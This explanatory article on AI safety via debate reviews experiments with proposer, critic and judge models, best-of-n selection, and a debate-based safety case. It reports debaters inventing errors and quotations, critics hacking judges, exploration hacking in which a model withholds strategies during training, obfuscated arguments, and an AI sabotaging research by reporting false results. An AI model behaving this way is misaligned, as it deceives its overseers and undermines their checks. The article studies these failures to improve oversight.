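The researchers also tested whether Bob was failing because he couldn't tell right solutions from wrong ones. They froze Alice's solutions and rewarded Bob according to the answer key, and he learned to classify her solutions correctly. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. Debate was founded on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.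 This test shows how much that claim depends on the judge, since a critic who can recognise the truth may still struggle to get it accepted.

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Extra debate turns helped more with this weaker judge. Adding Bob's critique slowed the judge's decline, and letting Alice reply to Bob brought her accuracy close to what she achieved under the ordinary judge with a critique alone. However, the players' behavior got worse, with Bob inventing errors and quotations and Alice responding with accusations.

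Finally, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and her peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level. They call this a relatively mild test and have not tried it on a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, simulated the pressure of training without changing any model. Its method, best-of-n, draws n attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest. If an answer ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the method picks it with probability

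(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The judge's favourite among 50 answers therefore has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. The same formula is used for critiques with the ranking reversed, so the critiques that most damage a solution are more likely to be chosen.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique, which cost about $500 per question. The questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean, and Sonnet normally solved each one in at most 60% of attempts. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker model.

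Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming questions raised the judge's scores but lowered the accuracy of the chosen solutions. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Arcadia Alignment also gave a lone proposer as much extra thinking as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the lone proposer did better on proofs.

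Selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference compared with using an ordinary one. According to a follow-up comment under the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, but picking the harshest added almost nothing in most settings. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from using more critiques rather than from competition.

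By contrast, in Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The difference may be because reinforcement learning lets Alice discover what a fixed critic tends to miss and use it on every later problem, while best-of-n can't carry a trick from one question to the next. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and doesn't treat its null result as conclusive, because the questions may have been too easy or the selection too weak for a better critic to matter.

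One of its transcripts also shows that a critique can convince the judge even when part of it is wrong. An incorrect program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point in a network. The critic tested it on a network with a central starting point and two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and claimed that the right answer was 4. The judge's probability that the program was correct fell to zero, compared with 59% after a weaker critique. The right answer is 5, because the first move reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more moves on average. The formula does fail on this network, but the critic's value was also wrong. The judge had to answer in a single word, so it could not write out a calculation to check the claim.

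### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies, without training any models, when a critic improves a judge's verdicts. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just summarising them.

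Their measure, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. With one pair of models in consultancy, the judge accepted every answer, which made it right 60.8% of the time but earned a macro-F1 of only 0.378. The updated results in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *When does debate help a weak judge?*, cover eight combinations of models and tasks:

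| Task | Debater / judge | Answer alone | Answer and one-sided defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
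| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate beat the one-sided defence by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight rows. Against the other baseline, in which the judge saw only the answer, debate gained 15 to 19 points in three rows and 5 in another, but made almost no difference or did worse in the remaining four. On the mathematics problems, every judge was less accurate after hearing only the proposer's defence than after hearing no argument.

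Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. The judges' performance also depended heavily on whether the critic was right. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of this difference arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably just accepting the critic's opinion without evaluating it.

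A reader objected that because the critic is free to agree, the game is a more elaborate grader and not an adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their game isn't adversarial and said they hope to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial games. Accepting the critic's verdicts without checking them is harmless while the critic is trying to be accurate, but it gives the critic an easy way to win once training rewards every rejection.

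### What a training run can establish

A trained debater that wins unfairly is a real counterexample. Its strategy is clearly plausible, because a model has found it and used it. For example, Google DeepMind's unrestricted critic defeated correct solutions so often that the game had no useful completeness with that judge.

A training run that produces no counterexample shows much less than one that does. If 300 randomly chosen debates contain no unfair win, the true rate could still be 1%, since at that rate 300 debates would contain none about 5% of the time. The estimate also covers only the strategies the models found in that run, with one judge and one set of questions. Longer training or a more capable model might find others. A run in which the models learn nothing, like Guan and Hou's, provides evidence about the training method but hardly any about the game.

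Obfuscated arguments could easily have gone unnoticed in all these experiments. In the proposer-critic games, the judge reads a whole solution, so a proposer has no large unseen tree in which to hide an error. Guan and Hou used a shallow tree and measured nothing related to obfuscation. Obfuscated arguments could also be too rare to have much effect on average accuracy. If a dishonest player won with such an argument in 1% of debates, overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point, half the gain that Google DeepMind reported.

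Irving's 2025 complaint that follow-up experiments lacked the statistical power to detect the problem therefore still applies. So does Barnes's call for well-trained judges who get the right answer almost every time. Irving told her that this standard had distinguished her experiments from some later ones.

Guan and Hou suggest doing the work in stages. Experimenters would first make sure that the final judgements are reliable, then that the prover's subclaims bear on the claim, then that the estimator's probabilities are accurate. They would test obfuscation only after the two players can train together stably. The test would use deep trees with hidden flaws and branches that differ greatly in how hard they are to check. It should also include long honest arguments that look similar, so that a judge can't pass by rejecting every long argument.

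### Theorems and measurements in a safety case

In a safety case, a developer argues, with evidence, that a system will not cause serious harm where it is used. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The argument's four main claims need different kinds of support.

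The developer must first show that training has produced debaters whose strategies are close to the best possible. A theorem can establish that such strategies exist within realistic computing limits, and measurements can show that further training brings little improvement, but neither rules out exploration hacking, in which a debater withholds good strategies during training. One proposed check is to keep Alice fixed and continue training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not withholding good strategies.

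Google DeepMind ran a related but weaker check by pairing each player with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of the run, the win rates were fairly steady and showed no clear cycles. This suggests training had settled, but the check can't detect a better strategy that neither player tried.

The developer must also show that debaters who play this well are mostly correct. The sketch requires a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every branch of the argument. The plan was to rely on prover-estimator debate, but its first published theorem later needed correction, so a safety case that cited the theorem at the time would have contained a false step. Even a correct proof would not show how often people misjudge the final claims. To measure this, the sketch proposes trial debates on questions with known answers, with the caveat that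 accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. The judge-hacking results make this requirement harder to meet, because the judge must be accurate on the arguments that trained debaters produce.

The remaining claims are that the error rate stays low after deployment and that the company can tolerate the errors that are left. The system would keep training on debates about its own work. It would run experiments in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and return something like a research paper, and the data centre would then be reset. A version of the model trained as a checker would debate the paper's accuracy several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper had a 10% chance of passing each check independently, it would pass three checks one time in a thousand. However, repeated checks by the same model may miss the same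 errors, in which case the extra checks add little.

The sketch states that nobody can yet make a strong argument of this kind. It has no method for ruling out exploration hacking and no evidence that the relevant questions have stable arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly, saying that they too often justify a system after developers have built it. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch partly meets that standard because it covers both original training and retraining during use. Such a safety case would also include failed runs, among them those in which the critic took over the game until the researchers limited its words.
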